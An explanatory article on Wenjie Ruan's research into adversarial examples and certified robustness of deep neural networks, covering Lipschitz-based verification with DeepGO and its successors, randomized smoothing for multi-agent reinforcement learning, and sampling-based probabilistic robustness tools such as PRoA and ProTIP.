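# Wenjie Ruan's work on safety verification and certified robustness of deep neural networks

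## Wenjie Ruan's career and the basic terms of robustness research

Wenjie Ruan is a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool. He studies whether deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition and language systems, keep giving the right answer when something disturbs their inputs. They often don't, and even a network that labels photographs with high accuracy can change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Since about 2014, a large research field has developed around finding such alterations, training networks to resist them, and proving that none exists in a given case. Ruan has worked on all three, and much of his output since 2018 concerns proof. He produced almost all of it with co-authors, most often Xiaowei Huang, who is also at Liverpool.

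### From control engineering to neural networks

Ruan's former staff page at Lancaster University lists a first degree in automation, a master's in control science, and a job as a control system engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all before his PhD at the University of Adelaide. In his thesis, *Device-free human localization and activity recognition* (Ruan, 2017), he designed a system to help elderly people live independently at home, a subject unrelated to the safety of neural networks. The system used cheap radio-frequency tags, and software that worked out from their signal strength where the resident was, what they were doing and whether they had fallen. In his experiments it located a person with 95% accuracy on average and detected 90.8% of falls. These figures are success rates on the cases he tested, which is the usual way to judge such a system. In most of his later work,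 he seeks a stricter kind of result, a statement about every case in a defined set.

Ruan turned to neural network verification at Oxford, where he was a postdoctoral researcher from 2017 to 2019, formally on a mobile robotics project. Marta Kwiatkowska, an Oxford professor, works on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. She and Huang, whose University of Liverpool page mentions his earlier post at Oxford, had begun to apply it to neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning* (Ruan, Yi and Huang, 2021) describes their 2017 paper with two colleagues, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, as one of the first on the subject. Huang co-wrote both works, so that assessment is not independent, but the 2017 paper had 623 citations by August 2021. In 2018 Ruan, Kwiatkowska and Huang published the paper behind DeepGO, a tool that bounds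 a network's outputs. Ruan's Oxford page from the end of this period lists verification and safety of deep learning first among his interests, but its three selected publications are still about tobacco drying and radio tags.

He then became a lecturer at Lancaster. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) still gives his address as Lancaster in September 2020, and *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) gives it as Exeter a month later. By 2021 he was a senior lecturer at Exeter. He probably moved to Liverpool around 2023, the year his doctoral student Tianle Zhang changed from Exeter to Liverpool. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives his current address as Liverpool's Department of Computer Science. Some listings still give Exeter, including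 an online bibliography headed *Wenjie Ruan*, which counts at least 96 papers up to 2025.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. In the 2020 paper on universal attacks, Zhang and colleagues show that the image classifier VGG19 labels a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird, as a sturgeon after an alteration that a human viewer would miss.

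The definition depends on human judgment, as Xu and colleagues make explicit. They start with an input that a person and the network label the same way, and then change it. If the person would still give it the same label but the network confidently gives it another, the changed input is an adversarial example. If the person would now label it differently but the network's label stays the same, they call it an invariant example. A proof that a network's label never changes is therefore useful only for inputs that a person would also label alike.

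Human perception is hard to express in a theorem, so researchers use a distance to measure how much an input has changed. The *perturbation set* is the set of changed inputs that a robustness claim covers. It is usually a norm ball, which contains all inputs $\hat{x}$ with $\|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le d$, where $x$ is the original input and $d$ is the radius. With the $L_\infty$ norm, every pixel may change by up to $d$. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The $L_0$ norm, or Hamming distance, counts how many pixels differ, not by how much.

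None of these distances matches human vision very well. The attack on the jacamar picture moved pixels slightly sideways and added no noise. The result looks nearly identical to the original, but its $L_\infty$ distance from it is large. A correct guarantee for a small $L_\infty$ ball around the original might therefore not cover the altered picture.

### Failing to find an error and proving there is none

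An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the network's label. Attacks commonly compute how the network's loss, a number measuring how wrong its output is, responds to each pixel. They then nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back inside the set if it has strayed out, and repeat. If the label flips, the attack has found a counterexample, which refutes the claim of robustness. If the label does not flip, the network may be robust, or the search may have got stuck. As Xu and colleagues note, attacks can falsify robustness claims but cannot verify them.

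*Verification* means proving that a property holds for every input in the perturbation set, including untested ones. It produces a *certificate*, a computed guarantee that the network's answer stays the same throughout a stated set. The certificate is often a radius within which no change to the input can alter the label.

Verifiers can themselves be wrong, and their most serious error is to declare an unsafe case safe. A verifier that never does this is called *sound*. A program that certified nothing would be sound but useless, so much of the research aims to certify more of the safe cases without giving up soundness. One way to look for unsoundness is to plant a known counterexample in each test case, so that any verdict of "verified" exposes a fault in the verifier. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method, and in two of its configurations the verifier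 correctly rejected all of the planted cases. It also found failures in 60% of the cases without planted counterexamples. Like attacks, planted cases can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, so showing that a verifier is sound requires a mathematical argument.

### A classifier small enough to certify by hand

Consider a classifier with two inputs and no layers, which computes the score

$$s(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2$$

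and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. At the input (0.7, 0.2) the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the answer is A with a margin of 0.3. Now let each input change by up to $r$, in either direction. The first input can lower the score by at most $r$. The second has weight −2 and can lower it by at most $2r$. Together they take away at most $3r$, so the score stays at or above $0.3 - 3r$, which is positive for every $r$ below 0.1. That is a complete certificate. It covers infinitely many inputs and nobody had to test any of them.

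No certificate could guarantee a radius larger than 0.1. At $r = 0.1$ the worst case is the input (0.6, 0.3), where the score is exactly zero. Slightly further out, at (0.59, 0.31), the score is −0.03 and the answer is B.

The same example shows that a search can miss adversarial examples that exist. When $r$ is 0.11, they fill a small triangle in one corner of the square of allowed inputs, about 0.46% of its area. Someone who tried 100 random perturbations would have a 63% chance of seeing no error. Probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations, would be above 99.5% here, which may be enough for some purposes. A gradient attack would reach the bad corner in one step because the score falls fastest in the same direction everywhere, which is not true of real networks.

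The factor of 3 in this calculation is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number $K$ such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. The certified radius was the margin divided by $K$, or 0.3/3. Xu and colleagues prove the general version. Their margin is the gap between the network's confidence in two labels, minus any safety allowance the user wants. Their $K$ is the greatest rate at which that margin changes between $x$ and any other point in the ball. Moving a distance $d'$ reduces the margin by at most $K d'$, so the margin cannot fall below zero if $d'$ is at most the margin divided by $K$. The proof does not depend on the network's internal structure, but $K$ must not be underestimated, because the resulting ball may contain adversarial examples. Overestimating $K$ is safe and only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

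Both $K$ and the radius depend on the distance used. With straight-line distance, the classifier's constant is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ and the certified radius grows to about 0.134. With Hamming distance, even one changed input cannot be certified, because setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score to −0.4.

### One input and a whole dataset

Everything so far concerns the neighbourhood of a single point. At (0.43, 0.2) the same classifier also outputs A, but the margin is 0.03 and the certified radius only 0.01. A certificate holds only around the input it was computed for, so a network's overall robustness needs a separate definition.

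Robustness usually means a proportion of test inputs. Researchers fix a perturbation radius and count the inputs on which an attack fails, or those that a verifier certifies as robust. The attack count is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed, and the verifier's count is a lower bound if the verifier is sound. The gap between them can be wide. An average can also hide large differences between classes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, examined a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to maximise the network's loss. Under attack, the network still recognised automobiles confidently but did far worse on cats.

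Another dataset-wide question is whether one fixed perturbation, called a universal perturbation, can fool the network on most images. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues combined added noise with small shifts of pixels and reached success rates of up to 90.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 99.24% on the larger ImageNet collection. If every image in a dataset had a certificate for noise of a given size, no universal noise pattern of that size could fool the network on any of them. The reverse does not hold, because a network might resist every universal pattern and still have a separate adversarial example close to each image. Even a large test set also leaves out the images the network will receive later.

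### Why layers spoil the calculation

The hand calculation worked because the weights 1 and −2 apply everywhere, so the worst corner of the square is known in advance. A deep network puts a non-linear function between its layers. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and the network's effective weights depend on which units are on. These weights can therefore change as the input moves within the perturbation set. For any one pattern of on and off units, the problem is linear and easy to solve. But $n$ units that can switch allow up to $2^n$ patterns, which is roughly $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

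*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), which Ruan also co-authored, describes the reachability problem as NP-complete. The problem is to find which outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs. The paper credits the result to the 2018 work with Huang and Kwiatkowska, among others. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. This describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier.

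The obvious workaround is to bound each layer separately and combine the bounds, which is sound but can be very loose. Suppose two units both compute the ReLU of the same input $x$, and the network's score is the first minus the second plus 0.3. The two units always cancel, so the score is always 0.3 and the network's answer never changes. A layer-by-layer bound treats the two units as independent, so it allows them to shift by $r$ in opposite directions, subtracts $2r$ from the margin, and certifies only radii below 0.15. This looseness tends to build up over many layers.

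The problem is especially severe in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed each result into the next. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) describe how approximation errors pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time. They split a unit's range of values into parts on which the ReLU is exactly linear. This again multiplies the number of cases to check, so they split only at the time steps that contribute most to the property they want to prove. They certified more cases than with approximation alone, but the method took longer to run.

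Network size remains the practical obstacle to verification. In 2020 Xu and colleagues wrote that constraint-solving verifiers such as Reluplex could handle networks with a few hundred hidden units, at a time when image classifiers in ordinary use had millions. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the networks people want to verify have also grown. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that two leading deterministic verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on large networks that label every pixel of an image, under the large perturbations used in that study.

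## Bounding a network's outputs by global optimisation: DeepGO and its successors

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) introduced DeepGO, a tool that runs a network on chosen inputs and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound its outputs for the inputs in between. This was an alternative to bounding each layer separately, which gives loose results, and to checking every ReLU activation pattern, which takes too long.

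### The reachability problem

The user supplies a trained network $f$, a box of allowed inputs, and a function $o$ that turns the network's outputs into a single number. DeepGO looks for the lowest and highest values of $w(x) = o(f(x))$ over the box, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Since $w$ is Lipschitz continuous, it has no jumps, so it also takes every value between the two.

The choice of $o$ determines what the search computes. If $o$ is the confidence in one label, the result is the range of that confidence. For safety verification, $o$ can be the original label's margin over the highest-scoring other label, which must stay above zero throughout the box. Ruan and colleagues prove the equivalent statement with the margin's sign reversed, so that it must not rise above zero. They give the error of this decision as $2\epsilon$, so a result less than $2\epsilon$ from zero is inconclusive.

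### One input: the sawtooth bound

Suppose a single input $x$ varies between 0 and 1, and $K = 2$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin $w$. DeepGO first evaluates the margin at the two ends and finds, say, $w(0) = 0.8$ and $w(1) = 0.6$. The margin can change by at most 2 per unit of $x$, so it stays on or above both the line $0.8 - 2x$, which falls from the left end, and the line $0.6 - 2(1-x)$, which falls from the right end. The two lines form a V, and the margin cannot go below it.

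For any two neighbouring points $a < b$, the bottom of the V lies at position $x^*$ and height $z^*$:

$$x^* = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{w(b)-w(a)}{2K}, \qquad z^* = \frac{w(a)+w(b)}{2} - \frac{K(b-a)}{2}$$

Here that gives $x^* = 0.55$ and $z^* = -0.3$. The true minimum therefore lies between −0.3 and 0.6, the lowest value seen so far.

DeepGO next evaluates the network at 0.55, where the margin could be smallest. Suppose $w(0.55) = 0.5$. Two shallower Vs replace the first, with bottoms at $x = 0.35$ and $x = 0.75$, both at height 0.1. The lower bound rises from −0.3 to 0.1, and the upper bound drops to 0.5. If the only question is whether the label can change, the search can stop, because the margin is positive everywhere.

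DeepGO repeats the step to find the minimum. The lower bound takes on a sawtooth shape, and DeepGO makes each new evaluation at its lowest point. The search stops when the upper and lower bounds are no more than $\epsilon$ apart.

The search must eventually stop. The sides of each tooth have slope $K$, so while the gap between the bounds exceeds $\epsilon$, every new point lies more than $\epsilon/K$ from its neighbours. With $K = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the points are more than 0.05 apart, so at most 20 of them fit between 0 and 1.

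### Several inputs: searches inside searches

With two inputs, DeepGO runs an outer search over the first. To evaluate one value of $x_1$, it fixes that value and runs a complete inner search for the worst $x_2$. A third input adds another level, and so on:

$$\min_{x} w(x) = \min_{x_1} \min_{x_2} \cdots \min_{x_n} w(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

The inner searches return approximate answers, and Ruan and colleagues show that the errors add up across levels. With eight levels and a tolerance of 0.05 at each, the final result could be off by 0.4, which is a lot for a confidence between 0 and 1. The tolerance at each level must therefore be much smaller than the error allowed in the final result.

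Nesting also determines how many evaluations are needed. If each level needs 20, two inputs need 400 and eight need about 26 billion. That is the worst case, and DeepGO reduces the number by always continuing whichever unfinished search looks most promising, but the number still grows steeply as more inputs are free to vary.

The number of neurons does not appear in this calculation. A bigger network takes longer to evaluate and may have a larger $K$, but its extra neurons don't multiply the cases to check, as they can for a constraint solver. Consistent with this, Ruan and his co-authors prove NP-hardness by translating a standard logic problem with $n$ variables into a four-layer network with $n$ inputs, so the difficulty grows with the number of inputs.

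### Where the guarantee depends on K

Everything above assumes that $K$ is at least as large as the steepest slope of $w$. Such a $K$ can be computed from the network's weights. Ruan and colleagues prove that layers with sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax functions are Lipschitz continuous, and earlier work had shown the same for ReLU and max-pooling layers. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a large enough value for the whole network.

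The product is often far too large, though. With $K = 20$ in the example, the first lower bound would be −9.3 and the search might need close to 200 evaluations. The authors therefore also let DeepGO estimate $K$ as it goes, from the steepest slope between neighbouring points, multiplied by a safety factor $\eta$ greater than 1:

$$K = \eta \max_j \left| \frac{w(y_j) - w(y_{j-1})}{y_j - y_{j-1}} \right|$$

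For the three points in the example, the slopes are about 0.545 on the left and 0.222 on the right, so a safety factor of 1.1 gives $K = 0.6$. The teeth now reach down only to 0.485 and 0.415. The lower bound is 0.415 and the upper bound is 0.5, so the search ends if the tolerance is 0.1.

But a function with $K = 2$ can pass through the same three points and dip to 0.1 near $x = 0.35$. A user who required a margin of at least 0.4 would have received a false certificate, so DeepGO is not sound when $K$ is estimated.

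The authors reply that the estimate does not compromise convergence, because the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest true slope as the number of points goes to infinity, and the safety factor lifts the estimate above the true one. This does not help a run that stops after three evaluations, because the stopping rule relies on the estimate before later points can correct it.

Even convergence in the limit is doubtful, because it requires the points to fill the whole interval, and DeepGO only ever refines the deepest tooth. Suppose the tolerance is small enough for the search to continue, and the margin to the right of 0.55 dips gently to 0.45 with no slope above 0.5. DeepGO will keep refining that stretch. The tooth on the left, at 0.485, never becomes the deepest, so the search never finds the dip to 0.1, however long it runs.

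The proof still holds for any $K$ that is a true upper bound. But Ruan and colleagues do not state how they obtained $K$ in their experiments, so it is hard to tell which reported ranges are proven and which are good estimates.

### The 2018 experiments

The first experiment compared DeepGO with two constraint-solving tools, SHERLOCK and Reluplex, on six networks, each with two inputs and one output. Five had a single hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons, and the sixth had six layers and 250 neurons. DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average. SHERLOCK averaged about 3 minutes, with most of its total time spent on the last two networks. Reluplex took almost 14 minutes on the network with 200 neurons and timed out on the four that followed.

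These figures are a rough comparison at best. Ruan and colleagues took the rivals' timings from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own six networks on its data, so the tools did not run on identical networks. The rivals also had the advantage of a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran on a laptop. However, the test problem had only two inputs, which is close to the easiest case for DeepGO's nested search.

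The second experiment used seven networks of 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. In each test, the pixels in one of four eight-pixel patches could take any value from black to white, while the other 188 pixels stayed fixed. The analysis covered 20 images, with a tolerance of 0.05.

In one case, the shallowest network was 99.95% confident that an image showed a zero. DeepGO calculated that this confidence could range from 74.36% to 99.98% over all changes to one patch. The confidences sum to 100%, so no other digit could exceed 25.64%, and the label was safe. If the tolerance applies to the whole result, the lowest confidence is still above 69%. For an image of a nine, the deepest network's confidence ranged from 1.8% to 100% over changes to another patch, and at the low end it classified the digit as an eight. A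 third network's confidence stayed above 94% for the same image and patch. None of the seven networks was safe in every case.

The results are reasonable evidence that a network's depth does not limit the method. The authors also claimed that it could handle state-of-the-art networks with millions of neurons, but these tests did not show this for whole images. A certificate for eight pixels does not cover attacks that change any other pixel. The authors left the larger models trained on ImageNet to future work.

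### How the successors changed the problem

Later tools by Ruan and his co-authors mostly kept the Lipschitz assumption and changed what they searched over. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the Hamming distance and averages the safe radius over a test set. Its tool, DeepTRE (L0-TRE in the preprint), tries a grid of values for every group of $t$ pixels in every image. With 20 digit images and $t = 1$, this requires 15,680 small searches, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. The number of searches grows exponentially with $t$.

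On one small network, the first round gave an average safe radius of 1.97 pixels, close to the final value of 2.1. The possible error grows with $K$ times the grid spacing, so a coarse grid can miss a narrow dip. The version published in 2019 suggests that Hamming distance is a good proxy for certain physical attacks.

DeepGame turns the search into a game. One player picks a feature of the image, such as a group of pixels, and the other decides how to change the pixels in it. When both players try to cause a misclassification, the game measures the distance to the nearest adversarial example. When the first player tries to prevent one, the game measures how robust individual features are to attack. In a lecture, Kwiatkowska presented games and global optimisation as two ways to exploit Lipschitz continuity.

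DeepAgn needs no access to the network's internals, so it can also handle recurrent networks. But deriving a safe $K$ requires the weights, so without them someone has to supply $K$ or the program has to estimate it.

Global optimisation works best for geometric verification because rotation, scaling and shifting in two directions give only four numbers to search, whether the image has 196 pixels or 150,000. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this called GeoRobust. It cuts the four-dimensional box into thirds, evaluates the centres, and continues with the pieces that could contain the minimum for some value of $K$. GeoRobust analysed a ResNet50 image classifier in a few seconds per image.

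Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters tended to resist geometric changes better, and adding layers seemed to help more than widening them. GeoRobust's search needs no Lipschitz constant, but proving that it has finished requires one. GeoRobust stops when its budget runs out and estimates its lower bound from observed slopes, so the objection to DeepGO's estimated $K$ also applies to it. The approach also needs a formula for the change, and Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that such formulas cannot capture changes such as different weather conditions.

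3DVerifier, another tool that Ruan co-wrote, certifies networks that classify point clouds, which are objects recorded as sets of points in space. A point cloud has far too many coordinates for a nested search, so 3DVerifier instead passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network's layers, including layers that multiply two computed quantities.

### Do transformers satisfy the assumption?

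Attention layers, the core of a transformer, also multiply quantities they compute from the same input, and such a product can change faster as the input gets bigger. For example, $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant over all numbers, but its slope never exceeds 2 between 0 and 1. Standard attention likewise has no finite $K$ over unlimited inputs, but a vision transformer can have one because pixel values are limited.

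Zheng Wang and Ruan argued in 2022 that vision transformers are Lipschitz continuous. They modelled the layers as a Cauchy problem, a differential equation with a given starting value, and tracked how a perturbation of the input develops from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues cite that paper, among others, to justify running GeoRobust on vision transformers. Lipschitz continuity means that some $K$ exists, but the sawtooth bound needs a specific value that is small enough for the search to finish.

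### Deterministic verifiers in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools at an annual competition. Neither DeepGO nor any of its successors was among the 13 tools that took part in the latest round (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) or the seven ranked a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

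α,β-CROWN won both times. Like 3DVerifier, it passes linear bounds through the layers, and where these are too loose it splits the problem into cases. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

These verifiers can now handle networks far larger than the few hundred neurons of 2018. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these problems allowed a single pixel to change, and others the whole image. Some problems remain difficult even on much smaller networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems from six networks trained to be certifiable. One of these networks classified 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 35% when every colour value was allowed to change by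 up to 8 steps out of 255.

Transformers are even harder to verify. The competition used two small ones, with two and three layers, and allowed input changes of one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported all 200 as safe, but this result should be treated with caution. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with adversarial examples, so a wrong "safe" would probably go unnoticed, and ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

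The entry most similar to DeepGO was SobolBox, which came twelfth. It treats the network as a black box and uses optimisation to look for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. It solved every problem in the benchmarks with two and four inputs, and 84% of those for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. On a sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, it solved 19%, all by finding counterexamples. SobolBox uses a different search from DeepGO's, so these scores are only indirect evidence about DeepGO, but they fit the expectation that such methods do well until the number of free inputs grows.

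## Guarantees from random sampling, and training for robustness

The tools in the previous section need a Lipschitz constant or access to a network's layers, and they slow down as inputs or networks grow. Sampling, which needs neither, means running the network on many randomly perturbed inputs and counting the answers. Ruan and his co-authors have used it to give two kinds of guarantee that are easy to confuse.

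Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer with its most common answer under random noise, and certifies that *no* perturbation within a stated radius can change that answer. The certificate is probabilistic only because the method estimates how common each answer is from a random sample. The probability that a misleading sample makes the certificate wrong is small and fixed in advance.

Probabilistic robustness measures how often a prediction holds under perturbations drawn from a stated distribution, so it tolerates rare failures. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of a perturbation set scores 99.9% if the perturbations are drawn uniformly from the set, and a user who encounters only this random noise will see one error in a thousand. But those errors are adversarial examples, and an attacker who can search for them has to find only one to make the model fail.

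### The smoothing radius

To smooth an image classifier, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, run the network, and repeat thousands of times. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. It says that the smoothed label cannot change within the straight-line distance

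$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. That is a small change. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, scaled from 0 to 1, it moves each by about 1.5 steps out of 255.

The theorem works because moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the label frequencies can change. In the worst case, $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. In the example, both reach 50% at $r = 0.32$.

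This argument applies to networks of any size or structure. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed model, which needs many runs for each answer. A larger $\sigma$ gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but the noisier images make the network less accurate. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 99% lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.9995, so the radius can't exceed about $3.3\sigma$, or 0.83 here.

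Gaussian noise suits images but not words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends randomized smoothing to attacks that change text and an image together.

### Agents that act over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Certifying a single decision is not enough, because one changed action alters everything the agent sees afterwards and the user cares about the total reward. The chance of error also grows with the number of tests. With four agents, 100 steps and a 1% chance of error in each test, the chance of at least one wrong certificate is about 98%.

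Mu and her co-authors dealt with this for teams of agents in the 2022 paper. At each step, every agent takes its most common action under noise, and the team's certified radius is the smallest among its agents. To limit errors, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false certificates among those issued, a weaker guarantee than that all of them are right. They also multiplied each agent's p-value by a measure of how much its action matters to the team's reward. That measure can be less than 1, and the procedure's usual guarantee may not hold for p-values shrunk this way. They left agents that fail the test out of the minimum, so the radius does not cover them.

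A separate tree search finds a lower bound on the total reward. Where it cannot certify an agent's most common action, it also follows the second most common one, and the lowest reward on any branch becomes the bound. The experiments used 10,000 noise samples and an error level of 1%. In Checkers, a game for two agents, a team trained with a method called VDN had a certified radius of 0.0117 at $\sigma = 0.03$ and 0.0309 at $\sigma = 0.1$. Its guaranteed reward was 79.84 in both cases, the same as it received under a real attack. A team trained with QMIX, another method, had larger radii, up to 0.0384, but a reward of only 19.96. In Switch, a game for four agents, the VDN team had a guaranteed reward of 14 at a radius of 0.036 and received 14.4 under attack.

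The authors also tested the method on a single agent playing Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road. Their bound was tighter than the one in *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used the Lipschitz continuity of the agent's smoothed reward estimates.

These radii limit the change to each observation. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the attacker's total budget for a whole game and certifies the average total reward. It builds on *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), which bounds the probability that the reward exceeds each of several thresholds. Suppose an agent playing with noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ scores at least 150 points in 90% of games. An attacker with a total budget of 0.1 can reduce that share to no less than $\Phi(1.28 - 0.5)$, or 78%. If scores are never negative, the average score stays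 above 117.

Thresholds discard information about the scores between them, so ReCePS uses the whole distribution of rewards. An attack of limited size can change the distribution of games only by a limited amount, which the authors measure with a family of distances called f-divergences. They then seek the lowest average reward of any distribution within this limit. A duality theorem reduces this problem to finding the best values of two numbers, and any values give a valid bound. The authors can therefore choose the numbers using 1,000 noisy games and compute a bound with 99% confidence from 10,000 new ones.

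They prove that their bound is at least as tight as the threshold method's. In experiments it was visibly tighter for larger attack budgets, especially in Freeway, but the advantage shrank as $\sigma$ grew. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for the threshold method. ReCePS also covers attackers who change some of the agent's actions, provided the agent itself takes a bad action with a fixed probability. The bound applies to the average over many games, so a single game can still go much worse. For attacks on observations, the authors also assume the attacker can alter each frame only once, when the agent first sees it.

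### Estimating how often a model fails

For probabilistic robustness, the main question is how many perturbations to try. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple answer. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being further off, it is enough to take

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent samples. An error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence needs about 26,500 samples, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion.

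That is often more than is needed to reach a decision. If the first 50 perturbations produce 20 errors, the user can conclude that the network fails more than 5% of the time without testing another 26,450. But Hoeffding's inequality requires the user to fix $n$ in advance. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good has many chances to stop on a misleading result.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a version that allows for repeated checking. After $n$ samples, the margin of error is

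$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}$$

PRoA stops sampling and certifies the input when the estimated success rate minus this margin reaches the required level, or rejects it when the estimate plus the margin falls below that level. With a tolerance of 5% failures and 99% confidence, PRoA needs about 2,800 samples to certify an input on which the network never fails, and about 54 to reject one where 40% of perturbations cause errors. Borderline cases would take many more samples, about 72,000 at a failure rate of 4%.

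The bound requires more samples than necessary when failures are very rare, because it does not use the lower variance of rare events. A user who committed in advance to 90 samples and saw no errors could conclude, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. PRoA is also conservative because it counts a perturbation as harmless only if every label's confidence changes by less than half the gap between the top two labels, although many larger changes would leave the answer the same.

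The experiments covered rotation, shifting, scaling, colour changes and blurring on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a tolerance of 5%. The CIFAR-10 results show how much worst-case and typical robustness can differ. When images could shift by up to 30%, a grid search found no errors by an ordinarily trained network on 62.8% of images, while PRoA certified 79.4%. So for at least 16.6% of images, the grid search found a shift that caused an error, even though PRoA certified that fewer than 5% of shifts would.

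In the ImageNet tests with reported sample counts, PRoA used an average of 2,420 to 9,950 samples per image, at a confidence of $1 - 10^{-10}$. It certified 54% of images under rotation for a ResNet and 41% for a vision transformer. A certified image can still have a rotation that causes an error, and DeepGO's worst-case bounds and GeoRobust are meant to detect such rotations. PRoA's results also apply only if the rotations in real use resemble the ones it samples. A network could fail much more often if its camera is badly mounted and always tilts to one side.

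### When the output is itself random

A text-to-image model gives different pictures each time it receives the same prompt, so a changed picture proves nothing. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, therefore compare distributions of pictures. They define robustness as

$$R(x) = \sum_{x' \in V(x)} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[D_{x'} = D_x]$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, and $p(x')$ is the probability that random typing errors turn it into $x'$. The set $V(x)$ contains only the misspelled versions that are close in meaning to the original according to CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space, so it excludes typos such as "bell" for "ball". $D_x$ is the distribution of pictures for the prompt $x$, and the last factor is 1 if the typo leaves that distribution unchanged and 0 otherwise.

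Nobody can observe the whole distribution, so ProTIP generates a set of pictures from each version of the prompt. CLIP scores how well each picture matches the original wording, and a statistical test checks whether the misspelled version's scores are significantly lower. Generating pictures takes a lot of computation, so the test has five stages and can stop early if a difference is clear or very unlikely to appear. An outer loop repeats this for new typos, using PRoA's adaptive margin.

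In one experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with errors in 10% of the words, the test classed 347 of 400 altered prompts as harmless. It classed 246 of these after the first stage and 97% before the last stage. It also detected 68% of the harmful prompts early. For another prompt, the authors report that 70 to 100 altered versions were enough to show a robustness of at least 0.8, but the same prompt failed with errors in 20% of the words. ProTIP can also rank defences. Across 36 prompts, the spell-checker Autocorrect helped more than two alternatives.

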